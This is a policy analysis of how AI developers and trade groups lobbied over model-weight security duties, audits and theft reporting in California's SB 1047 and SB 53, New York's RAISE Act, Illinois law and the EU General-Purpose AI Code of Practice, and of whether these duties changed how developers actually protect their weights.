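Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* warns that developers could also lose the public's goodwill. This risk is probably smaller for stolen weights than for stolen customer data, since someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may notice no difference after a theft. Banks and government agencies are more likely to care, because they often check a supplier's security before signing a contract. Losing a single contract worth $20 million a year would hurt a developer more than a $1 million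 penalty.

Insurers could add to the pressure to comply by charging more after a violation or refusing cover until the developer improves its controls. They can also reduce that pressure by paying some of the costs of a violation. California forbids insurance for penalties and restitution in the Attorney General's suits under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself.

### The developer's own loss from a theft

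Developers can argue that they would protect their weights without the threat of fines, because a theft would be very expensive. A rival could offer the same model without paying to train it, and investors might lose confidence. There is some evidence that developers react to security failures before any penalty. The Los Angeles Times reports that after the Hugging Face attack, and before California sued, OpenAI said it was "investing significantly more" in its ability to stop misbehaving models. But governments were already watching closely, so fear of regulation may have contributed.

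For some thefts, the developer's loss may be larger than society's. If a competitor used stolen weights to sell a cheaper chatbot, the developer would lose revenue but customers would pay less. Society would still lose if developers then invested less in new models, but the developer would already have a strong reason to prevent such a theft.

The incentive is weaker when the thief wants the model for something other than business. A foreign intelligence service that used it secretly for cyberattacks wouldn't take any of the developer's customers. The hospitals and power companies it attacked would suffer most of the harm, and they would struggle to prove which model the attackers had used. Even with proof, they could recover no more than the developer and its insurers could pay. The developer also loses less from a theft once it has released a better model, but the old weights may remain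 just as useful for an attack.

Suppose a $50 million security upgrade would reduce the chance of theft by two percentage points, and a theft would cost the developer $1 billion. The upgrade would save the developer $20 million on average, so it would not be worth buying. If the theft would also cause $5 billion of damage to other people, the upgrade would prevent $120 million in total losses on average, far more than its price. If the upgrade also removed a 5% chance of a $600 million fine, it would save the developer another $30 million on average, and the developer would break even. If the fine were $1 million, the additional saving would be only $50,000.

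## What developers asked for in California, New York and Illinois

Developers asked state lawmakers for changes to these duties and penalties while the bills were being written. A reader can trace a company's influence by placing its letters and testimony between the dated versions of a bill, then comparing what it asked for with what changed next. For example, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists versions of SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, dated 3 July and 19 August 2024. Anthropic sent lawmakers a list of requests on 23 July, so comparing those two versions shows which of the requested changes appeared in the later text.

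Requests about security, or about how to check it, need a separate column from opposition to the whole bill. For example, a company that asks for more time to report a theft wants to change the bill, whereas a company that wants only federal regulation opposes it entirely. Some requests are harder to sort. A request for penalties only after a catastrophe isn't explicitly about model weights, but it would let a developer protect them poorly without being fined.

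### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it in late August. At first it would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing to train, as well as some expensive modified versions.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to have "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" before training such a model. These protections had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled attackers with large resources, such as state intelligence services. Protections that stopped only ordinary criminals would hardly have been enough. SB 53 does not specify any type of attacker.

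SB 1047 also provided several ways to check compliance with this duty. The developer's safety and security protocol had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the developer had followed them. A protocol that promised only "appropriate access controls" would probably have been too vague. From January 2026, an independent auditor with access to unredacted material would have checked each year whether the developer complied with the bill's own requirements. The auditor would therefore have had to judge whether the security was reasonable, as well as whether the developer had followed its protocol.

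Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign a statement of compliance and describe how they had verified that the developer complied. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, even if nobody had been hurt.

The bill's large penalties rose with the cost of training the model. The attorney general could have sought them only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Stealing weights might have counted as property theft, although a court could have decided that the clause covered only other people's property, not the developer's own. If a developer protected its weights badly but no one stole them, the state could probably have sought only a court order.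 SB 53's penalties do not require the violation to have caused harm or an imminent threat.

### The August 2024 amendments

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were stricter in some respects. They would have required developers to certify the safety of their models, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) objected that the certainty this required was impracticable. It also objected to the division's broad powers and to the possibility that a developer would have to delete a model.

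More than 130 startup founders signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Wiener disputed this. A developer that honestly misjudged a risk would not have committed perjury, which requires a deliberate lie.

In its letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood but promised to do so if lawmakers made all the changes it requested. It wanted every developer of a model that cost over $100 million to train to publish a safety and security protocol. Under its proposal, the state would neither prescribe nor enforce the protocol's contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only against developers that failed to publish or implement a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an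 imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened and a poor protocol had contributed to it, the developer would share liability.

Anthropic didn't ask lawmakers to remove the cybersecurity duty or the audits. But the limits it proposed on enforcement would have prevented the state from enforcing the cybersecurity duty before a catastrophe or an imminent risk of one. Its one specific request about storing weights was that courts order "full securing" of a dangerous model instead of deletion. The developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and keep those under high security.

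Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed the perjury penalty, the division and the explicit references to deletion, according to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. They gave the division's three most important tasks, including the rules for auditors, to an existing body, the Government Operations Agency. Calvin, now at Encode, then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill. He pointed out that existing law on giving false documents to public agencies would still apply to compliance statements.

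The amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. They also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with a duty to take "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard.

The same amendments made audits stricter. The state's rules for auditors became binding instead of advisory, and auditors who knowingly made material misrepresentations could face civil penalties. Developers had to publish redacted protocols and audit reports, rather than send them only to the division. The final bill also set audits to start in 2026, earlier than the 2028 date proposed in a June analysis for the California State Assembly.

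In a second letter on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and the version it had suggested. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but wasn't certain. Auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including its duty of "reasonable care", and Anthropic feared that poorly run audits might neglect the most important safety questions. It also regretted that lawmakers had kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, the checks on large customers of cloud computing companies and the broad whistleblower protections.

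### Letters against the whole bill

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) asked Wiener to leave frontier models to the federal government. It said the state's attorney general and the proposed Board of Frontier Models would be taking on national security work. It warned that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts and that engineers might leave California. It also cited voluntary commitments to the White House as a useful framework. It made no request about the cybersecurity duty, the audits or the compliance statements.

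Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, although OpenAI had objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols. It had not objected to anything the protocols had to contain.

Meta objected partly to how compliance would be checked. In June its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, accused Wiener of creating "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Auditors need a standard, and there is still no agreed, detailed list of controls for securing model weights. But there are established ways to test encryption, access permissions and alarms, so the objection is weaker for weight security than for predicting whether a model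 could help someone build a weapon.

Meta also argued that developers would release fewer open models if they might be responsible for what other people did with them. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, The Markup reports.

Trade groups mostly opposed the bill throughout. In a letter of 26 March, CalChamber (2024) and its allies said that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the United States' lead. After the amendments, CalChamber (2024) and a coalition acknowledged the changes on perjury and the timing of training, but wrote on 23 August that most of their core concerns remained. Their main complaint, which amendments to the audits could not have resolved, was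 that developers would be liable for harm done with models that others had built on theirs.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to models that nobody used in high-risk settings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes parts of his veto message, and in those parts he did not criticise the cybersecurity duty or the audits.

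OpenAI got the outcome it wanted, but Newsom rejected its main argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The outcome therefore does not show that OpenAI's letter persuaded him.

### How SB 53 lost its audits

After the veto, Newsom appointed a working group of academics and policy experts, which reported in June 2025. Wiener used its recommendations in SB 53. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date it said it chose to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Its first analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), dated 16 July, presented the audits as a way to carry out the working group's advice on outside assessment.

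By 5 September the audits had gone, along with other provisions that would have made weight security easier to check.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 in July 2025, with proposed audits | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Reasonable protections, including against advanced attackers | Describe security practices "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" weight security |
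| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026, against the bill's requirements | Yearly from 2030, against the developer's own protocol | None |
| Reporting stolen weights | Within 72 hours, if the theft raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, for any unauthorised access or theft | Within 15 days, if death or bodily injury results |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Not protected |

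The change to incident reporting may matter as much as the loss of the audits. Under the July text, the attorney general would have learned of every theft of weights that a developer discovered, and could have asked how it happened and compared the answer with the developer's protocol.

The late changes also strengthened SB 53 in places. The July version required developers to write, implement and publish a protocol. The September version added an explicit duty to comply with the document, now called a frontier framework, and to review it every year. It also banned materially false statements about whether a developer was following its framework. These additions give the state a stronger case against a company that publishes good security rules and then ignores them.

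In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the removal of audits among the changes. It named the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. The committee did not say which group had asked for which change.

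Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the date of the version without audits. It was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter. Anthropic praised the working group's principle of "trust but verify" and preferred SB 53's disclosure rules to the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates". But disclosure alone does little to verify what companies do. Anthropic had told Newsom the year before that transparency alone could let companies declare very weak practices and face only public disapproval. It had wanted a stronger incentive, such as liability for catastrophes, but SB 53 does not add that liability.

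OpenAI, Meta and Google do not appear in the committee's summary of the bill's supporters and opponents. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's requirements if they signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 partly fits this request because it lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead. These must be at least as strict as SB 53, and the EU Code doesn't qualify because it isn't federal.

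Meta called the signed law a positive step. Google and Meta both belong to CCIA, so they may have influenced its position, but a trade group's letter doesn't prove that every member wanted each change in it.

### New York, Illinois and the audit bills of 2026

New York's RAISE Act had a cybersecurity duty worded almost the same as SB 1047's until the March 2026 amendment removed it. The bill also seems to have required yearly third-party audits when its sponsors introduced it, but not when the legislature passed it in June 2025. The bill's successive versions on the legislature's website would confirm this.

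RAISE is also the bill most clearly tied to political spending. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign in November 2025 against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had sponsored RAISE and was running for Congress. The committee was founded in August 2025, so its money can't have caused any cuts made before the June vote, but it could have influenced the negotiations that led to the March amendment or discouraged lawmakers elsewhere from sponsoring similar bills. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation.

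Illinois then enacted SB 315, which requires the kind of audit that California had dropped. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have. Like the audits proposed for SB 53, they check whether a developer follows its own framework. Both are less demanding than SB 1047's audit would have been.

California returned to audits in 2026 but did not make them compulsory. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 offered certified developers a legal defence against some lawsuits over harm. The signed version gives them less protection, letting a court consider an approved audit as evidence. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the committee that proposed audits for SB 53, introduced AB 1405. Its registry of auditors could help build an auditing industry, which the committee had expected to take until 2030 to develop.

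OpenAI and Anthropic both backed audit-related bills in 2026. This was not a big change for Anthropic, whose August 2024 letter had listed third-party auditors among the ways to keep regulation adaptable. OpenAI's support is more surprising because it had opposed SB 1047, but the newer bills asked for less. A developer audited against a framework it wrote itself is unlikely to face an unexpected standard. Under SB 813, a good audit may also help a developer in court. A company that already pays for outside reviews loses little if its competitors have to do the same.

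In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. It had also preferred federal regulation in 2024, but at that time it cited voluntary commitments as part of the solution. Mandatory national rules could improve checks on weight security, depending on whether they include audits or incident reports and whether they replace stricter state laws.

### Matching requests with results

| Provision | Request or objection | Who made it | Outcome |
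|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, perjury penalty | Remove it | Anthropic; CalChamber also objected | Removed in August 2024 |
| SB 1047, Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Anthropic; CalChamber also objected | Abolished, with some tasks moved to another agency |
| SB 1047, enforcement before harm | Limit it to protocol failures, false statements and imminent risks | Anthropic | Partly granted; court orders remained possible |
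| SB 1047, deletion of models | Let developers keep a few highly secured copies | Anthropic | Explicit references to deletion removed |
| SB 1047, incident reports | Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours | Anthropic | Refused; SB 53 later allowed 15 days |
| SB 1047, whole bill | Leave the subject to the federal government | OpenAI, CalChamber | Vetoed for other stated reasons |
| SB 53, audits from 2030 | Unspecified "opposition concerns" | No group identified | Removed by September 2025 |
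| SB 53, other ways to comply | Accept the EU Code or a federal agreement | OpenAI | Partly granted, for federal rules only |

An amendment that follows a company's letter may have another cause. In July 2024, Anthropic asked lawmakers to drop the Frontier Model Division, and they did so in August. But CalChamber had already objected to it, and Wiener told startup founders in July that he was open to dropping it. A sponsor may also tell a company privately what he is willing to concede before the company writes its letter. OpenAI mentioned several months of discussions with Wiener's staff, which a reader can't compare with the bill.

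Lawmakers' explanations are better evidence of developers' influence than the timing of amendments. Wiener said that the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic therefore probably had some influence, though a sponsor who needs votes also has a reason to publicize his concessions. The committee's account of SB 53 is good evidence that opposition led to the removal of the audits, but not that any particular developer asked for the removal.

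### Did the changes protect good practice or remove verification?

In 2024 Anthropic drew on its own experience to argue against prescriptive rules. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. In its view, a state agency with no experience of building models could easily make worse mistakes and impose them on the whole industry.

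This argument is strong for testing a model for dangerous abilities, because researchers are still inventing the methods. It is weaker for weight security, which relies heavily on established ways of protecting secret files. SB 1047 also let developers choose how to protect the weights, as long as the protection was reasonable. Anthropic itself expected the argument to weaken with time. In August 2024 it wrote that a prescriptive framework might make sense in as little as two or three years, which meant August 2026 at the earliest.

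Critics say that lobbying weakened SB 53. Winshell (2025), in the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, argues that the law traded away safety and liability provisions. The committee's list of changes supports this view on verification. Under pressure from opponents, lawmakers removed an audit that followed the advice of the governor's own working group.

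Nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed SB 53 if it had required audits starting more than four years later. Defenders of the compromise can argue that he might have vetoed a stricter bill, as he did SB 1047, and that California now has a law developers must obey. They may be right, but he signed SB 53 even though it also covers only the largest models, which was his main stated objection to SB 1047.

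The worry about locking in poor practice also doesn't explain most of the cuts that matter for weights. An auditor who checks whether a developer follows its own protocol doesn't stop the developer from improving it. A duty to report every theft of weights can't lock developers into outdated controls, because it doesn't tell them how to store the weights.

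## What developers asked for while the EU Code was drafted

The second and third of the EU Code's three public drafts would have required signatories to protect their weights to RAND's SL3, the level that should withstand organised criminals and insiders. The final Code specifies no level and lets each developer set its own security goal. Most companies' comments on the drafts are not public, so it is harder than in California to find out who asked for this change.

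### How the drafting worked

The AI Office chose 13 independent experts to write the Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, which covered security. Around 1,000 participants could comment, according to Euronews (2025). Developers of general-purpose models also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) dates one to 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft.

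| Date | Stage | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Opening consultation closed | 427 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Comments due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final Code | None invited |

The dates of the first two drafts come from the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) and its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the date of the third. The final text came ten weeks after the AI Act's 2 May deadline.

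The chairs had only three weeks between the end of comments on the first draft and the release of the second in December. They warned that they might not yet have considered some of the clauses they left unchanged, so an unchanged clause doesn't show that they had rejected a request to change it.

### How the security text changed

In the first draft, the chairs covered safety and security in a single measure. They asked which cybersecurity standards should apply at different levels of risk, according to Mondaq's *EU unveils first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

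Respondents wanted something more concrete. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert and the other chairs, made security a separate commitment, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". It encouraged, but didn't require, signatories that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. The chairs said they expected feedback on the level they had chosen.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept SL3 after that feedback. It required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent", and higher levels as specified in separate measures. It also added AI systems to the insiders that signatories had to guard against.

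| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required level | SL3 | At least SL3 or equivalent | None; the developer sets a Security Goal |
| Attackers who don't work for a state | "Highly motivated and well-resourced" | "Well-resourced and motivated" | Covered, with no stated level of skill or resources |
| State attackers | SL4 or above encouraged if the developer expects them | Higher levels as the measures specify | Covered if the developer expects them |
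| Targets for coverage | 100% of copies of unreleased weights | None | None |

Removing "well-resourced" may matter as much as removing SL3. A developer that names rich criminal groups in its Security Goal still targets much the same attackers as before, but a developer can now promise to stop "external attackers" without specifying how capable they are. The AI Office would then have to argue that the goal was too low for the model, whereas under the third draft it could have started from RAND's description of SL3.

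Under the third draft, for example, a signatory that relied on Google's own Security Level 2+, which builds on SL2, would have had to show that this level was equivalent to SL3. Under the final Code, the signatory has to show only that its security goal suits its models and that its controls meet that goal.

The final text is stricter than the December draft in some ways. The chairs had asked for checks "on a regular basis" on who could access the weights, and the final Code lists a check at least every six months. It also lists periodic tests of staff integrity, where the draft had background checks and training. A signatory that expects state attackers must now include them in its security goal.

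The final Code exempts models less capable than one that anyone can download. The December security commitment had no such exemption. The final Code may also protect fewer assets. The third draft required signatories to protect algorithmic insights, training data and training code as well as weights. The final commitment largely repeats Article 55, which mentions the model and its physical infrastructure, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover the theft of a training method.

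The chairs explained many of their changes in the second draft, but they don't appear to have published a similar explanation for dropping SL3. They may have dropped it because RAND's scale comes from a research report, not a formal standard, and nobody certifies companies against it. The chairs had also argued that a fixed list of safety measures could become outdated or even counterproductive. That doesn't fully explain why they removed the minimum level, because the words "or equivalent" had already let developers use newer controls.

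### Outside reviews and reports to the AI Office

The second draft included "frequent security reviews by an accredited third party" among the measures for testing a signatory's defences. The final Code accepts equivalent measures, so a signatory could argue that its own staff had tested the defences just as well.

Developers' recorded objections were about a different check, in which outside experts assess whether a model is dangerous before its release. According to the chairs, developers said that outside assessment was still an immature field and that making it mandatory could turn it into a system of advance approval. Other participants wanted outside assessment to be mandatory. The chairs compromised by requiring it only for certain risks. It would apply if the developer couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to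 do the assessment itself. A developer that searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor could rely on its own staff.

The third draft required outside assessment unless a model was "sufficiently safe". In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the think tank Centre for European Policy, Küsters still found the role of external evaluations unclear. This dispute affects weight security only indirectly. An assessor testing a model for dangerous abilities wouldn't normally inspect the servers that store it, but the developer has to guard against theft through the assessor's access.

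From the second draft on, signatories had to send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk that they placed on the market. The chairs let them leave security details out of the public version if publishing them would undermine their defences. The final Code kept this approach.

The duty to report incidents seems to have become stricter. The second draft covered serious incidents as defined in the AI Act, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The chairs only encouraged developers to report near misses, so a developer could have argued that it didn't have to report a stolen copy of a model that no one had yet misused. The final Code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, according to Mondaq. It appears to allow five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, but a checker should confirm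 this in Measure 9.3. If so, the Code added a duty to report thefts in the same summer that California narrowed its own reporting duty.

### What companies are on record as asking for

The AI Office planned to publish only a summary of the opening consultation, with aggregated results and no direct quotations from respondents, according to the consultation form reproduced in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act* (2024). A company's comments may therefore be public only if someone chose to release them or another law required it.

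The best record of one developer's requests is in Germany's official lobby register. Its entry *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025) lists six papers that Google sent to German ministries and members of parliament between October 2024 and February 2025. Google sent the longest, at 102 pages, to the economy ministry on 15 January, the day comments on the second draft were due. It may well contain Google's detailed response, so it is the first place to look for an objection to SL3.

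On 17 February, Google sent the finance ministry a two-page *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* and members of parliament a one-page German paper, *AI Act Code of Practice*. Google complained in both papers that the Code went beyond the AI Act and that its disclosure rules threatened trade secrets and cybersecurity. Neither paper mentions SL3, encryption or the theft of weights.

Google's security argument was against disclosure, not against protecting the weights. It claimed that disclosing detailed information about parameter counts, training infrastructure and energy use would create vulnerabilities. This is plausible for infrastructure, since a description could help a thief choose a target. It is less convincing for parameter counts, because knowing how many weights a model has would do little to help a thief reach them. Google suggested reporting model size in bands instead.

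Google also opposed compulsory third-party risk assessments, which it said could expose intellectual property and create bottlenecks. In the German paper, it said they applied at every step of development. That was an exaggeration, because the second draft required outside assessment before release only for certain risks.

In February, Google objected that the draft's performance indicators created perverse incentives and distracted from real safety work. In March, the chairs removed all the indicators, including the target of applying the security controls to 100% of copies of unreleased weights. Google's objection makes sense for some indicators, such as the share of licensees who report evidence of risks, but it is weak for the security target, because a developer that protected every copy would be doing what the commitment required.

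Several providers also wrote a joint *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They marked it confidential, but it is in the register because Google sent it to the digital ministry on 25 February. The companies welcomed some clarifications in the second draft. They cautioned that the paper might not cover all of their individual views, so the omission of a provision doesn't prove that every company accepted it.

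Trade groups mostly complained about the burden. Some published their responses, including ACT (2024) on the first draft and the German internet association eco on the third, in its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Twelve digital associations called the third draft encouraging but insufficient and said its reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final Code appeared, the German digital association Bitkom said in *EU stellt hohe Anforderungen an KI-Anbieter* (2025) that the Code was simpler than the first drafts and closer to the law, but it still expected difficult risk assessments and a lot of bureaucracy.

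### The complaint of privileged access

In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. It reports that 15 American companies were invited to the provider workshops, nearly half of the list. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Sources said that participants never received the promised minutes.

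In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and they couldn't unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint to the European Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because developers were a small minority of the participants but had more direct contact with the people writing the Code. Some separate meetings on security were justified, since engineers would be foolish to describe their defences to hundreds of organisations. But the AI Office could have shared minutes with the sensitive details removed.

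The groups have strong evidence of industry influence on other subjects. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the chairs to make large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk. The chairs did so in the third draft. The chairs also softened several copyright duties. One non-profit representative said the industry had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

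The investigation does not mention SL3. It found that obligations generally became encouragements between the second and third drafts. The security commitment, however, became stricter. In December the chairs only encouraged signatories to go beyond SL3, but in March they wrote higher levels into the commitment. The investigation came out before the final Code, so it doesn't cover what happened to SL3 afterwards.

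The groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties could be problematic, though they were not automatically a conflict of interest.

The European Commission had not replied to the groups by the time they published their investigation. Kroet (2025) reported in June, in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions. The groups said the Commission had still not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The chairs had written in March, before the investigation appeared, that they were trying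 to make the process as transparent as possible, but their statement does not answer the investigation.

Tech Policy Press's *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued in June that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access while they pressed for a weaker Code. SL3 disappeared from the Code between March and July, which is consistent with that accusation but doesn't show that any of these companies asked for its removal.

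### Calls for a pause

The chairs were also under growing political pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that by March 2025, European lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act feared that lobbying by American companies and the Trump administration would weaken the rules. In April, the European Commission announced plans to cut red tape for AI. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, described the resulting political situation as a challenge for the Code.

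At the end of April, the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Corporate Europe Observatory. The published accounts describe no objection to protecting weights. Such an objection would have been odd, because most of the weights the Code covers belong to American companies and foreign spies are among the most likely thieves.

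In early July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to suspend the AI Act's main duties for two years. They reportedly complained about unclear and overlapping rules, not about having to secure their models. But a two-year pause covering general-purpose models would have delayed the duty to secure weights until August 2027.

The Commission refused to delay, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, and the security duty for new models took effect that August.

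### The Code since July 2025

The European Commission does not appear to have published a revised security text as of early December 2026. In the third draft, the chairs expected regular reviews and said signatories would have to sign any update separately. They also described the Code as a possible bridge to a formal European standard. Such a standard could restore a minimum level of security.

Developers' answers to the AI Office's August 2026 questions about theft could provide evidence for a revision. The case for a minimum level would be much stronger if several developers turned out to have planned only for unsophisticated criminals. If they all planned for well-resourced groups anyway, bringing back SL3 would require little extra work from them.

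### Did industry weaken the security provisions?

The final Code is weaker than the third draft on the point that matters most for checking compliance, because it no longer includes SL3, an external minimum against which to judge a developer's security goal. Industry pressure is a plausible cause. Google said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's innovation and economic goals "than where it began", so it evidently thought the drafting had moved in its direction. But Google did not connect that remark to security, and the chairs could have removed SL3 because they preferred a flexible goal.

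The evidence that industry accepted the basic duty is stronger. Developers and trade groups criticized the copyright rules, outside assessments and reporting, but in their published statements they did not ask to remove encryption, access limits or protection against insiders. Many of these controls were in the December draft and are still in the final Code. Large developers may have accepted them because they already used them and had little to change.

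Responses to the third draft and the minutes of the provider workshops could show who wanted SL3 removed. Members of the public can request these documents from the Commission under EU law, but it can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests. The Commission would find it harder to refuse a request limited to comments on Commitment II.7, the third draft's security commitment, than one for the whole file, because a company can object to a security level without revealing how it protects its weights.

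## Whether the duties changed how developers protect weights

Developers may have accepted the Code's encryption and access controls because they already had them. If so, the new duties could have produced a lot of paperwork without making any weights safer. There is strong public evidence that the duties changed what developers publish, and some evidence that they changed who is responsible for security inside the companies. There is very little evidence that developers added technical controls because of the law, and none that weights became harder to steal.

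### What would count as evidence

To credit a law with better security, a researcher would need to know how developers protected their weights before and after the law applied. The researcher would also need to check whether developers the law did not cover improved just as much, and whether something else could explain the difference.

Suppose a law binds ten developers. Before it took effect, three of them required two people to approve every export of weights, and a year later eight did. If the number also rose from two to six among ten developers the law didn't bind, most of the improvement would probably have happened without the law. The law might account for one of the five additional developers, and with so few companies even that could be chance.

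Article 55's effect on how developers protect weights is hard to measure because the article binds most leading developers, leaving few others to compare them with. It is also unclear when the effect began. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, more than a year before Article 55 applied, so a sensible developer would have started adding controls early. A researcher could mistake those controls for part of the baseline and underestimate the law's effect.

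The AI Office could make a better comparison by looking at how a single company protects its older and newer models. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025. If a developer protects its newer weights much better than older weights of similar value, it may be responding to the law. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know how a developer protects any particular model.

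Outsiders mostly see developers' documents, which can change without any change in the security controls. A developer may have encrypted its weights for years before documenting it, or may document the encryption before finishing it.

### The record before the duties

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the best baseline in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored 16 companies on promises made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including one to protect unreleased weights. They divided that promise into three yes-or-no questions: whether the company kept weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. The average score on this promise was 17%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

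OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and Amazon and Google each earned one, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48, or 17%. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9% in one passage, which corresponds to 11 points. The three extra points match a table that gives Palantir full marks, but Wang and colleagues also list Palantir among the companies with zero. The 17% figure is therefore the one to use.

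These scores measure only what companies disclosed about their security. Wang and colleagues relied solely on what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a zero whenever they found too little evidence. They acknowledge that a company could have kept its promise without publishing any proof, and that describing security in full could weaken it. Anthropic lost a point because its policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that they restricted access to weights. Because there were only three questions, one such judgment moves a company's score by 33 percentage points. Some of the companies that scored zero develop few models of their own, so they may have had little to protect.

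Developers had promised to protect weights before any law required it. In August 2024, METR noted that every developer policy it had studied included a commitment to secure weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as models became more dangerous. But on 13 July 2025, less than three weeks before Article 55 took effect, the ratings site AI Lab Watch (2025) gave no company more than 5% for its preparations for extreme security. An undated review, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, found that companies either didn't claim to be secure against hacker groups or made dubious claims.

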